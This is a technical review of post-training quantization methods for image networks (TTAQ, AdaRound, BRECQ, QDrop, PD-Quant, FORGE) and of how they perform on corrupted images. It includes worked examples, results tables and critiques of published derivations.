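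Park, Jang and Park (2022), in *Symmetry Regularization and Saturating Nonlinearity for Robust Quantization*, target the average output error instead. If a filter has N weights and its inputs have mean m, rounding changes its average output by

N × m × (E[Q(W)] − E[W])

where Q(W) is a rounded weight and E averages over the filter. The change is zero if both averages are zero. A symmetric quantizer achieves this for a filter whose weights come in pairs such as 0.7 and −0.7, because the two rounding errors cancel. Their penalty sorts the weights, pairs the smallest with the largest and so on, and adds up the absolute sum of each pair. With 3-bit weights, it raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 from 66.81% to 69.69%.

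Park and colleagues leave depthwise layers out of the penalty because a symmetric filter with nine weights must have one weight of zero, which restricts it too much. The penalty therefore can't directly fix the filters that cause the most trouble in MobileNet. The full method also squeezes the weights into a bounded range and trains the network to tolerate small changes in them. For a W4A4 MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, they report accuracy of 67.08% with ordinary training, 68.23% with KURE and 69.87% with the full method.

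These training methods suit developers who plan for quantization before training, since Park and colleagues train their networks from scratch. Someone who receives a finished network can use only equalization and the corrections. All of the results above are for clean test images. Park and colleagues describe activations as an unsolved problem, because their distribution depends on the input.

### Matching moments under a shifted input

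Xiao and colleagues start from a filter whose inputs have shifted. They write its full-precision and quantized outputs as

y = W₁g(x₁) + W₂g(x₂) + … + W_N g(x_N)

ŷ = Q(W₁)g(x₁) + Q(W₂)g(x₂) + … + Q(W_N)g(x_N)

where g is the unknown change that the shift makes to each input. They want the squared error E[(ŷ − y)²] to be small relative to the signal E[y²]. The signal doesn't depend on the rounding, so they minimize the error alone, which is the square of its mean plus its variance.

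They assume that the shifted inputs are independent, with mean m and variance v. The full-precision output then has mean N × m × E[W] and variance N × v × E[W²], and the quantized output has the same formulas with Q(W) in place of W. From these, Xiao and colleagues derive the objective

(E[Q(W)] − E[W])² + (E[Q(W)²] − E[W²])

and ask for two conditions that make it zero:

- the mean condition, E[Q(W)] = E[W];
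- the second-moment condition, E[Q(W)²] = E[W²].

The mean condition is the one that Park and colleagues also use. To meet both, TTAQ normalizes each filter before rounding it:

Ŵ = α × (W − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's weights, and α is a fixed constant. TTAQ then quantizes Ŵ. The paper calls this step perturbation error mitigation.

A filter with the weights 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5 has a mean of 0.2, so the differences from the mean are 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7. Their squares average 0.25, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. With α = 1, the normalized weights are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, which round to 1, 0, 0 and −1 at a step size of 1.

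The rounded weights average zero, so the mean condition holds, but the second-moment condition fails because the mean square falls from 1 to 0.5. The normalization guarantees neither condition, although Xiao and colleagues state that both follow from it. For example, a less symmetric normalized filter with weights of 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1 rounds to 2, 0, 0 and −1, which raises its mean from 0 to 0.25 and its mean square from 1 to 1.25.

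Filters with many weights and small rounding steps come much closer to meeting the conditions. If 4 bits cover six standard deviations, the step size is 0.4 standard deviations, and rounding errors that are independent of the weights raise the mean square by only 0.4²/12, or about 1.3%. The percentage is the same for the original filter if its step size scales with its weights, so the improvement comes mainly from the small step, and normalization adds little.

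### The error in the derivation

The objective also has a more basic problem. Its second term treats the variance of the difference ŷ − y as the difference between the two variances. Both outputs come from the same inputs, so they rise and fall together, and the correct variance of the error is

N × v × E[(Q(W) − W)²]

This is the squared-rounding-error term from the earlier decomposition. Meller and colleagues, whom Xiao and colleagues cite for their error analysis, do use the average squared rounding error in their formula.

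The objective of Xiao and colleagues is right under one assumption, that the rounding errors are unrelated to the weights. The mean square of the rounded weights then exceeds that of the originals by exactly the mean squared error. But in that case no real quantizer could meet the second-moment condition, because that would require zero rounding error. If the errors are related to the weights, a quantizer can meet the condition and still have large errors, as in the earlier example where both of TTAQ's terms were zero and the squared errors added up to 0.4.

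Minimizing the objective as written would also ruin the network, because the second term is negative whenever rounding shrinks the weights. For a filter with mean zero, the objective is lowest when the quantizer sets every weight to zero.

Matching the second moments generally doesn't minimize the squared error for a given set of rounded weights. The multiplier that minimizes this error always gives a smaller mean square than the original filter's, unless the fit is perfect. In the four-weight example, the best multiplier for 1, 0, 0 and −1 is 1.4, which gives a mean squared error of 0.02 and a mean square of 0.98, lower than the original by exactly that error. The correction by Banner and colleagues would multiply by 1.414 and meet both of TTAQ's conditions exactly, with a slightly larger error. Both multipliers are far better than leaving the weights at 1 and −1, so matching the spread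 can still be a useful rule of thumb.

The error of the restored filter is what matters under shift. Restoring the filter means multiplying the rounded weights by σ/α, which is 0.5, and adding back the mean of 0.2. The table compares the restored filter with the original weights rounded directly at a step size of 0.5, which equals the normalized version's step in the original units. Both versions fit into 2 bits.

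| | Rounded directly | Normalized, rounded and restored |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized weights | 1.0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, −0.3 |
| Rounding errors | 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0 | −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Sum of errors | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Expected squared output error, m = 0.5, v = 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Same, input mean raised to 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Same, input mean 0.5 and variance 2 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

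Normalization makes this filter immune to a change in the input's mean, because its rounding errors add up to zero. It also makes the individual errors larger, so the filter does worse on the original data and worse still when the variance grows. With other weights, normalization would sometimes reduce both parts of the error. The example shows that the effect depends on whether a corruption mostly changes the mean or the variance. TTAQ's objective can't take this into account because it doesn't contain m and v.

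### Restoring the mean and scale

Without the restoring step, the normalized filter gives a different output from the original. For the inputs 1, 2, 0 and 1, the original filter gives 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.0. The normalized filter, before any rounding, gives 1.4 + 0.4 − 1.4 = 0.4. Multiplying by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.2. The remaining difference of 0.8 is the filter's mean, 0.2, times the sum of the inputs, 4.

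Batch normalization could undo a change of scale if the network updated the normalization statistics, which TTAQ's adaptation to incoming images may do. It couldn't replace the missing 0.8, because the sum of the inputs varies between images and a constant can only match its average. The device therefore has to add the filter's mean times the input sum. It can compute that sum once for all filters in an ordinary convolution, where they read the same inputs, but needs a separate sum for each filter in a depthwise layer.

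Xiao and colleagues write only that they can use "weight re-parameterization" to keep inference efficient, and they give no formula or link to code. Removing the filters' means would probably hurt the network's accuracy badly, so the implementation presumably restores them, but a reader can't reproduce the step from the paper alone.

Restoration also limits how much the method can do. A restored filter is a quantized filter with its own step size and offset. If each filter has its own step size before normalization, and the rule for choosing it scales with the weights, as both min-max and mean squared error do, then dividing by σ and multiplying back has no effect on the rounded weights. Cai and Li point out the same cancellation for their own normalization. Only subtracting the mean matters, since it moves the quantization levels relative to the weights. If all the filters in a layer share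 one step size, dividing by σ does help, because it equalizes the filters' spread, using standard deviations instead of ranges.

Normalization also doesn't remove long tails. Shifting or rescaling the weights doesn't change their kurtosis, so a filter with a kurtosis of 6 still has a kurtosis of 6 afterward.

### Evidence on corrupted images

The direct evidence for normalizing weights before rounding is one ablation by Xiao and colleagues, in which it reduced the error of a W4A4 ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C by 1.4 points. The network was also adapting to the incoming images during this test, and they don't report clean accuracy with and without normalization. The gain could therefore come from better rounding in general, which would also help on clean images, rather than from protection against shift specifically. The method may still be useful despite its flawed derivation, but the flaw removes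 the theoretical reason to expect more than a general improvement in rounding.

No later study appears to have tested weight normalization alone on corrupted images. Work since TTAQ has mostly changed other parts of the network. Deng and colleagues adapt a quantized network with one extra forward pass per image, and Cha and colleagues correct the activations and leave the weights as they are. *SandwichQuant* (Xia and Pang, 2026) tunes the scales and shifts of normalization layers before and after quantization, which changes the activations while the weights stay fixed. It raised the accuracy of a W4A4 MobileNetV2 from 0.33% to 66.11%, a similar kind of recovery to the one equalization achieved at 8 bits. Both results show better tolerance to quantization, but neither shows how the network would perform on noisy or foggy images.

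## Block reconstruction on calibration data

Weight normalization changes the weights before rounding and can still round each one to the nearest level, whereas reconstruction methods optimize the rounding itself. They run calibration images through the network and tune the quantized layers until their outputs match those of the full-precision model. On clean images, this gives far better accuracy than nearest rounding at 4 bits and below. It can also overfit the weights to the roughly one thousand calibration images, which is a risk when the model is used on images that look different.

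### Learning to round up or down

Rounding to the nearest level minimizes the error in each weight but not the error in the layer's output, because errors in different weights can cancel. *Up or Down?* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this by quantizing only the first layer of a ResNet-18 to 4 bits. Nearest rounding gave 52.29% accuracy on ImageNet. Of 100 random roundings, 48 did better, and the best reached 63.06%.

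To find good roundings without trying them all, they approximate the change in the network's loss. If d is the list of rounding errors, then

change in loss ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which records how each pair of errors interacts. Training ends near a minimum, where g is close to zero, so only the term with H matters. H is too large to use directly. Nagel and colleagues therefore assume that layers do not interact, and that each output of a layer affects the loss separately and by the same amount for every image. For each filter, the task is then to choose the rounding that minimizes

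E[(d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …)²]

This is the squared output error from the earlier decomposition, without the assumption that the inputs are independent. Multiplying out the square gives terms of the form dᵢdⱼE[xᵢxⱼ], so the calibration images affect the choice of rounding only through the average products of pairs of inputs. A corruption that changes those averages can change which rounding is best.

Trying every combination is still impossible for a large filter. The method, AdaRound, instead gives each weight an adjustable number h between 0 and 1 and computes

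w̃ = s × clip(floor(w / s) + h)

so that h = 0 rounds down and h = 1 rounds up. Here "clip" keeps the integer within the available bits. Gradient descent then tunes all the h values in a layer to minimize

‖f(Wx) − f(W̃x̂)‖² + λ Σ (1 − |2h − 1|^β)

Here f is the activation function, x is the full-precision input, and x̂ is the input from the already quantized earlier layers. The sum is a penalty that is zero only when every h is 0 or 1. While β is large, the penalty is almost flat and h can move freely. Lowering β later pushes each h toward 0 or 1.

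The tuning uses 1,024 unlabelled images and takes ten minutes for a ResNet-18 on one graphics card. With 4-bit weights and full-precision activations, the results were:

| ResNet-18, 4-bit weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | 23.99% |
| Nearest rounding with bias correction | 38.87% |
| AdaRound, ignoring errors from earlier layers | 66.56% |
| AdaRound, full objective | 68.60% |
| Full precision | 69.68% |

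Letting weights move to any level does not always improve accuracy. When Nagel and colleagues did this with the straight-through estimator, accuracy was 66.63%, about 2 points lower than with AdaRound. They attribute the gap to the estimator's biased gradients. *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes AdaQuant, another method that allows levels beyond the two neighbours.

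### How a tuned rounding fails on new inputs

The earlier example of two weights of 0.4, with a step size of 1, shows the risk. For the input (1, 1), rounding one weight up instead of rounding both down cuts the error from 0.8 to 0.2. For the input (2, 0), the same rounding raises the error from 0.8 to 1.2 if the weight rounded up is the one multiplied by 2.

Which rounding is better depends on how often the two inputs are large together. Suppose each input has a mean square of 1 and their average product is c. The expected squared error is 0.32 + 0.32c for nearest rounding and 0.52 − 0.48c with one weight rounded up, so tuning should round one weight up whenever c is above 0.25. If c is 0.9 on the calibration images but 0 in deployment, the tuned rounding has an expected squared error of 0.52 in deployment, compared with 0.32 for nearest rounding.

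Noise alone is less harmful than this suggests. If the two inputs are always equal on clean images, c is 1 and the squared error is 0.64 for nearest rounding and 0.04 for tuned rounding. Adding independent noise with variance v to each input raises these to 0.64 + 0.32v and 0.04 + 0.52v. At v = 1 the error of tuned rounding is already a little over half that of nearest rounding, compared with a sixteenth on clean images. Tuned rounding remains better until v reaches 3, an extreme corruption in which the noise is three times as strong as the signal.

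A network can also overfit when the source of the images doesn't change. The average products come from a small sample, so some of them are wrong by chance, and tuning fits those errors as readily as real patterns. A convolutional filter is applied at many positions in each image, which gives it plenty of data. This probably explains why AdaRound came within 2 points of full precision with only 256 images.

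### Tuning a block at a time

AdaRound tunes one layer at a time, so a layer can correct errors it receives from earlier layers, but earlier layers cannot adjust to what comes after them. *BRECQ* (2021) tunes all the weights in a block together. A block is a group of layers that the network's designers repeat, such as the pair of convolutions and the shortcut around them in a ResNet-18. The objective is

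E[Σ gᵢ²(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²]

where zᵢ and ẑᵢ are the block's full-precision and quantized outputs and gᵢ is the gradient of the network's loss with respect to that output. An error therefore counts more where the loss is more sensitive to it. Errors inside the block do not count at all if they cancel before its output.

The procedure tunes the blocks in order, from first to last. *VisionMX* (2026), which still uses this method, feeds each block the output of the quantized blocks before it and tunes it to match the output of the full-precision block. Both versions of the block include the shortcuts and normalization layers.

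*QDrop* (Wei, Gong and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods at W2A4 on clean ImageNet images. Tuning by block raised accuracy from 64.14% to 64.80% for ResNet-18, from 68.40% to 70.29% for ResNet-50 and from 41.52% to 53.34% for MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2 may have gained the most because its small depthwise filters leave a single layer little room to cancel its own errors.

*BRECQ* compared tuning by layer, block, larger stage and whole network, and found that whole-network tuning overfits 1,024 images. *Leveraging Inter-Layer Dependency for Post-Training Quantization*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, also lists a higher risk of overfitting as a problem with whole-network tuning, and adds regularization to make it work. *Pack-PTQ* (2025) argues that tuning single blocks misses the dependencies between them, so it tunes packs of several blocks together.

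### Switching activation quantization on and off

AdaRound and BRECQ originally tuned the weights with full-precision activations and set the activation step size afterwards. The tuned weights were therefore the same whether the activations would later have 8 bits or 2. Wei and colleagues found that this fails badly at very low precision, and compared four ways of handling activations during tuning. For a W2A2 ResNet-18, whose full-precision accuracy is 71.06%, they measured accuracy on the calibration images as well as on test images:

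| Activations during tuning | Calibration images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 19.82% | 18.88% | 0.9 |
| All quantized | 69.54% | 45.77% | 23.8 |
| Quantized, except in the block being tuned | 69.92% | 48.07% | 21.9 |
| Randomly quantized (QDrop) | 66.11% | 51.14% | 15.0 |

Quantizing the activations during tuning helps greatly, but most of the improvement on the calibration images does not carry over to other images from the same source. QDrop reduces this overfitting by leaving each activation in full precision with probability 0.5 at every tuning step and quantizing the rest. The deployed network quantizes all activations.

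The proposed explanation treats an activation error as an equivalent change in the weights. If an activation of 1.0 rounds to 1.2 and its weight is 0.5, the product is 0.6, the same as if the activation were exact and the weight were 0.6. Tuning with quantized activations therefore selects weights that tolerate small changes, a property called flatness. But the changes depend on the images, so when all activations are quantized, the network becomes tolerant mainly to the changes its calibration images produce. Randomly dropping the quantization of some activations varies the changes at each step, which extends the tolerance to more directions.

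Measurements of a ResNet-18 with 3-bit weights and activations fit this explanation. The trace of the loss's second-derivative matrix, which is smaller in flatter regions, was 122,894 after tuning with full-precision activations, 86,287 with all activations quantized, and 66,371 with QDrop.

QDrop makes a network tolerant of rounding errors, but a corruption can change activations by much more than half a step, and by amounts that are related across a whole channel. The paper's closest test to this case used calibration images from another source and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Dropping raised W3A3 accuracy by 1.0 point when the calibration images were everyday photographs from COCO, and by 6.8 points, from 21.74% to 28.58%, when they were the tiny images of CIFAR-100. Dropping therefore helps more when the two sources differ more, but it recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy.

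MQBench's *Image Classification Benchmark* compared AdaRound, BRECQ and QDrop on five networks at W3A3, treating activations in all three as QDrop does. BRECQ, which tunes by block, beat AdaRound by between 0.1 and 18.3 points, and QDrop, which adds dropping, beat BRECQ by between 0.9 and 4.2. Tuning by block gained more than dropping on four of the five networks, although the block methods also ran for twice as many steps as AdaRound.

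The main limit seems to be the small calibration set. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues tuned the same up-or-down choices for a W2A2 ResNet-18 with a quantization-aware procedure on the whole ImageNet training set. Accuracy rose from 46.64% to 57.49%, even though each weight was still limited to its two neighbouring levels. Part of the gain may come from training all the layers together, which the procedure also introduced.

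### Matching the final predictions

A small error in a block's output can matter a lot or very little, depending on what the later layers do with it. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *PD-Quant*, measure its effect on the predictions directly. They pass the quantized block's output through the remaining layers, which are still in full precision, and compare the resulting class probabilities with those of the original network. The objective is

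KL(p, q) + λ‖z − ẑ‖²

where p and q are the full-precision and quantized predictions, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and z and ẑ are again the block's outputs. The constant λ sets the weight of the block-output term.

That term looks like a minor addition, but the method collapses without it:

| ResNet-18 at W2A2 | Calibration images | Validation images |
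|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 70.90% | 71.01% |
| Predictions only | 70.51% | 1.07% |
| Predictions and block outputs | 71.09% | 49.16% |
| Predictions, block outputs and random dropping | 68.26% | 52.74% |

When tuned only on the original network's predictions, the quantized network almost matches the original on the 1,024 tuning images and is nearly useless on any others. It overfits, probably because it has too few targets. A thousand class probabilities for each of 1,024 images give about a million numbers to match, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights to round. Many ways of rounding can therefore reproduce the predictions without keeping the features that the original uses. Block outputs provide many more targets and force the network to keep those features.

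Liu and colleagues also adjust the calibration activations so that their mean and variance more closely match the values stored in the batch normalization layers, which summarize the whole training set. With this correction, PD-Quant reaches 53.14% at W2A2, compared with 51.42% for QDrop. At W4A4 the two differ by only 0.06 points, and PD-Quant takes 1.11 hours, compared with 0.43 for QDrop. The correction makes the calibration images more typical of the training set, so it should reduce overfitting, but it doesn't prepare the network for images unlike the training set.

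Matching predictions has a similar limit under shift. The objective keeps errors in the class scores small where they would change predictions on clean calibration images. These images usually have large margins, so rounding that preserves their predictions may still change the predictions for corrupted images.

### A consistency loss for disturbed inputs

In TTAQ, Xiao and colleagues add disturbed inputs to the tuning objective, after normalizing the weights. They follow QDrop's block-by-block procedure and PD-Quant's comparison of final predictions. For each block, they compute a prediction q from the ordinary input and a second prediction q′ after adding a small random perturbation to that input. In both cases the later blocks stay in full precision. The loss is

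½[D(p, q) + D(p, q′)] + KL(q, q′)

where p is the full-precision prediction and D measures the difference between two predictions. The terms in the brackets pull both quantized predictions towards the original, and the last term penalizes any disagreement between them. They call this perturbation consistency reconstruction.

Suppose an image shows a dog or a wolf and the full-precision network gives "dog" a probability of 80%. One way of rounding gives 70% on the ordinary input and 50% on the perturbed one. Another gives 60% on both. If D is also the KL divergence, as in PD-Quant, the loss is 0.192 for the first rounding and 0.092 for the second, so tuning would choose the second, although it is further from the full-precision network on the ordinary input. Without the consistency term, the losses would be 0.109 and 0.092, so the bracketed terms alone already give the stable rounding a lower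 loss, and the consistency term widens the gap.

The perturbation is random noise on a block's input, whereas real corruptions change activations systematically. In the late blocks of ViT-B, for example, corruptions mostly shrank the channels, which small random noise does not imitate. Xiao and colleagues warn that strong perturbations make the two predictions so different that the consistency term stops working, and that the perturbation strategy must be chosen carefully, but they don't state which perturbation they used or how large it was.

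They also justify the loss by noting that QDrop tunes the network with some activations in full precision and then runs it with all of them quantized. But the consistency term compares ordinary and perturbed inputs, so it does not directly remove that mismatch.

### TTAQ's results on ImageNet-C

The ImageNet experiments use networks from a standard public library, 1,024 randomly chosen training images for calibration, and QDrop's settings. The test images are corrupted at severity 5, the worst level. Every model, including those quantized with AdaRound, BRECQ and QDrop, also adapts to the unlabelled test images as they arrive, so the results do not show how a fixed quantized network performs.

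The table gives the mean error rate over the 15 corruptions, so lower is better:

| Mean error on ImageNet-C | W4A4 | W3A3 | W2A4 | W2A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AdaRound | 66.34% | 70.46% | 72.57% | failed |
| ResNet-18, BRECQ | 66.45% | 72.26% | 71.07% | 84.82% |
| ResNet-18, QDrop | 66.35% | 71.57% | 70.46% | 84.37% |
| ResNet-18, TTAQ | 65.17% | 69.49% | 68.99% | 82.71% |
| ResNet-50, AdaRound | 59.08% | 66.88% | 69.48% | failed |
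| ResNet-50, BRECQ | 59.64% | 69.46% | 67.53% | 89.59% |
| ResNet-50, QDrop | 59.44% | 67.11% | 66.20% | 89.41% |
| ResNet-50, TTAQ | 57.67% | 62.89% | 62.05% | 80.59% |

TTAQ has the lowest error in all eight columns of results. It beats QDrop by 1.2 to 2.1 points on ResNet-18 and by 1.8 to 8.8 points on ResNet-50. The largest gains are at W2A2, where TTAQ still misclassifies four images in five and is too inaccurate to deploy.

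The abstract reports that TTAQ lowers the mean error of 2-bit models by 10.1%. In the table, the largest gains at W2A2 are 9.0 points over BRECQ and 8.8 over QDrop, both for ResNet-50. The 9.0-point gain is a 10.0% relative reduction from BRECQ's error of 89.59%, which may be the source of the abstract's figure.

Xiao and colleagues also test ResNet-50 on a set they call ImageNet-K but don't define, where TTAQ's lead over QDrop ranges from 0.3 points at W4A4 to 5.9 at W2A2.

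The comparison has three weaknesses. First, it includes no full-precision network, so it does not show how much of the remaining error comes from quantization. The separate ResNet-18 table, the one with the arithmetic errors, does include a full-precision network adapted with TENT. But that network's error of 69.69% is worse than that of any W4A4 network above, so the two tables must come from different set-ups and cannot be combined. Second, the comparison omits PD-Quant, although TTAQ borrows PD-Quant's central idea. Third, TTAQ's rows include a special loss during adaptation that the other methods lack.

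### Clean gains that disappear under corruption

The same table provides rare evidence on whether better reconstruction on clean images also helps on corrupted ones. At W3A3, Wei and colleagues measured clean accuracies for ResNet-50 of 66.66% with AdaRound, 68.96% with BRECQ and 72.38% with QDrop. On ImageNet-C, AdaRound's error is slightly lower than QDrop's and 2.6 points lower than BRECQ's. The same reversal occurs with ResNet-18. At W2A4, however, the order on corrupted images is the same as on clean ones, with QDrop best and AdaRound worst. The implementations and original networks differ between the two papers, so small differences mean little, but QDrop's clean lead of nearly 6 points over AdaRound at W3A3 disappeared on corrupted images.

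Combining the two papers also gives a rough estimate of the extra loss under shift. The table shows how many points QDrop networks lose when their precision falls below W4A4, using figures for clean inputs from Wei and colleagues and for corrupted inputs from Xiao and colleagues.

| QDrop, compared with W4A4 | Points lost on clean images | Points lost on ImageNet-C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
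| ResNet-18, W3A3 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-18, W2A4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-18, W2A2 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, W3A3 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50, W2A4 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, W2A2 | 20.3 | 30.0 | 9.7 |

ResNet-18 has almost no extra loss except at W3A3, while ResNet-50 has some at every width. Both networks have more extra loss at W3A3 than at W2A4, even though W2A4 has coarser weights. This agrees with the finding for ViT-B that coarse activations do more damage under corruption than coarse weights.

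### Which part of TTAQ helps

Xiao and colleagues tested the parts of TTAQ by adding them one at a time to a W4A4 ResNet-50 that they had quantized with QDrop and adapted with TENT:

| Method | Mean error on ImageNet-C | Change |
|---|---|---|
| QDrop with TENT | 59.44% | |
| + weight normalization | 58.04% | −1.40 |
| + consistency loss | 57.88% | −0.16 |
| + class-balancing loss | 57.67% | −0.21 |

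The class-balancing loss, which is unrelated to quantization, adjusts the class scores during adaptation according to how often each class has appeared and how large its gradients have been. This keeps the model from favoring frequent classes over rare ones.

Weight normalization accounts for about four fifths of the gain. The step that adds the consistency loss accounts for about a tenth, but it also adds PD-Quant's prediction matching, so the consistency loss's own contribution is unknown. This step lowers the error on ten corruptions and raises it on five. The published error rates are all multiples of 0.02 points, which suggests 5,000 test images per corruption. The step's average improvement of 0.16 points would then be 120 images out of 75,000, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

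The consistency loss could matter more at lower precision, where tuned networks overfit more and PD-Quant gains more over QDrop. The ablation covers only W4A4, and the far larger gain for ResNet-50 at W2A2 remains unexplained.

### Small photographs and object detection

Xiao and colleagues do report full-precision results for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply the same 15 corruptions to small photographs. The quantized networks are all W2A4 and all adapt, and the corruptions are again at severity 5.

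| Mean error | CIFAR-100-C (ResNeXt) | CIFAR-10-C (WideResNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 29.41% | 16.20% |
| AdaRound | 34.35% | 17.46% |
| BRECQ | 34.73% | 17.43% |
| QDrop | 34.53% | 17.31% |
| TTAQ | 32.73% | 17.08% |

The paper's text gives TTAQ's errors as 32.45% and 17.04%, slightly lower than those in the table. In the table's results, TTAQ removes about a third of the loss that remains with QDrop on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-10-C it gains only 0.23 points over QDrop, and it does worse than all three older methods on impulse noise, glass blur and JPEG compression.

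Low contrast hurts the quantized networks more than any other corruption. On CIFAR-100-C, it raises QDrop's error to 36.63%, compared with 23.55% in full precision. This gap is 13.1 points, while the gap for every other corruption is at most 6.4. TTAQ reduces the contrast gap by 2.6 points. Contrast was also the worst corruption for DeiT-S with 4-bit weights, and among the worst for the 4-bit ResNet-18 trained with simulated rounding.

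For object detection, Xiao and colleagues quantized the ResNet-50 inside a Faster R-CNN detector and left the rest in full precision. They tested it on COCO-C, a corrupted version of the COCO photographs, at severities 1 to 5. The scores are mean average precision, so higher is better:

| COCO-C | W4A4 | W2A4 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaRound | 4.85 | 5.33 |
| BRECQ | 11.32 | 8.08 |
| QDrop | 11.54 | 8.41 |
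| TTAQ | 11.87 | 10.23 |
| Full precision | 12.86 | 12.86 |

The paper reports 8.85 for AdaRound at W4A4, but the 15 scores in that row average 4.85. That average would make AdaRound's 4-bit weights worse than its 2-bit weights, which suggests a fault in how this baseline was run. TTAQ beats QDrop by 0.3 points at W4A4 and by 1.8 at W2A4, where it recovers about two fifths of the loss from quantization. At W4A4, QDrop again loses most on contrast corruption, 4.6 points compared with an average of 1.3, and TTAQ recovers less than 1 of those points.

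## Correcting a quantized network after deployment

Reconstruction, normalization and calibration all happen before the network processes its first foggy or noisy image. Afterwards, the device can still use the unlabelled images it receives to recompute activation ranges, shift and rescale activations, or adjust a few parameters. This is called test-time adaptation, and all the networks in TTAQ's tests used it. The developer can also send the device a small correction trained elsewhere.

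### Computing a new range for each input

Dynamic quantization can adapt to a shift that shrinks or enlarges a whole layer's activations. Suppose a 4-bit quantizer covers 0 to 6 and low contrast shrinks a layer's activations to between 0 and 2.4. With the static step of 0.4, these activations use only seven of the 16 levels. A dynamic quantizer changes the step to 0.16 and uses all 16 levels.

Adjusting the step size helps less when channels change by different amounts, because they share one step size. In *FORGE*, Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a similar adjustment on a ResNet-20 with 8-bit weights and activations, adapting one activation step size per layer to corrupted images. It failed, and they attribute this to the differences between channels.

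Dynamic ranges also take more time and memory. A chip adds up the products in a layer as 32-bit integers. With a static range, it can convert each result to 8 bits immediately. With a dynamic range, it must compute the layer's whole output and find the smallest and largest values before converting. Holding that output at 32 bits takes four times the memory of the 8-bit version.

Frank and Ardis (2025), in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, looked for severe failures in a more elaborate scheme. A small second network takes each image and chooses a bit-width for the activations of every layer, under a fixed total budget. They trained the classifier and this second network together to fail, using the loss

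max(0, p − q + 0.01)

where p is the quantized network's probability for the class that the full-precision network chose, and q is its highest probability for any other class. The loss reaches zero only when the quantized network prefers a different class by at least 0.01. Another loss kept the full-precision accuracy high. In several cases, quantization then lowered accuracy by 10 to 65%, while networks trained to withstand it lost less than 2%.

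Frank and Ardis trained the networks to fail in these ways. Their study shows that a network can look normal in full precision and break when quantized, which matters to anyone who receives a model from an outside supplier. It does not show how often this happens by accident, or whether fog or noise would trigger it.

### Re-estimating batch normalization

Many convolutional networks already have layers that correct the mean and spread of each channel. For a channel with input x, batch normalization computes

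y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, estimated during training, and γ and β are learned parameters. When a corruption changes the channel's actual mean and standard deviation, the stored μ and σ no longer match them. Re-estimation replaces the stored values with ones computed from the incoming images, and it needs no labels or gradients.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, raised the accuracy of a full-precision ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7% in this way. The technique also works on quantized networks that keep their normalization layers. Deng and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of a W8A8 ResNet-50 at severity 5 from 18.3% to 31.6%. Accuracy rose 28 points each on elastic distortion and pixelation, but fell from 17.6% to 14.4% on defocus blur.

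The estimates need enough images. If a batch contains a single photograph or mostly one class, its statistics reflect that content as well as the corruption. *LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested TENT, which combines re-estimation with gradient descent on γ and β, on a full-precision ResNet-18. When images arrived one at a time and the corruption changed rapidly, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 76.3% without adaptation to 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

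### When the normalization layers have been merged

Quantized networks for small devices usually have no separate normalization layers to re-estimate. Engineers merge each one into the convolution before it, which saves an operation and leaves the full-precision output unchanged. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the merged weights and bias are

W′ = W × γ / σ

b′ = β − μ × γ / σ

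The device stores W′ and b′, so μ and σ no longer exist as separate numbers. Rehan and colleagues tested re-estimation on an 8-bit ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. It raised accuracy by 20.1 points when the network kept its normalization layers, but did not raise it after merging.

Their fix, FORGE, relies on a property of the merged convolution. On clean data, each output channel still has mean β and standard deviation |γ|. The device stores these two numbers for each channel, tracks the running mean m and standard deviation s of the outputs it actually produces, and computes

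x̂ = |γ| × (x − m) / s + β

Suppose a channel has γ = 1 and β = 0.5, and a corruption moves its output to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. FORGE changes an output of 1.25 to (1.25 − 1) / 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Each value is half a standard deviation above the mean of its own distribution.

FORGE raised the accuracy of the merged 8-bit network by 20.9 points, from 50.4% to 71.3%. TENT raised accuracy by 24.9 points, but on the full-precision network, because it needs gradients that the device cannot compute. The largest gains were under severe corruptions such as contrast, where accuracy rose from 25.4% to 79.0%. Correcting only three of the 21 layers, chosen using other corruptions, kept 93% of the benefit.

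The correction uses floating-point arithmetic. After each integer convolution, the chip converts the output to 32-bit numbers, corrects it and quantizes it again. On the ESP32-S3, a cheap microcontroller, the correction took 21.9 milliseconds and 8.3 millijoules per image, or 6.8% of the energy of running the network.

Dong and colleagues instead merge only the deeper half of a network and adapt the normalization layers in the shallow half. For each image, their method mixes the image's own statistics with the stored ones. It gives the stored statistics more weight when the two differ greatly, because a single image gives unreliable estimates, and it resets after each image. An 8-bit ResNet-18 with all its layers adapted improved from 75.9% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10-C.

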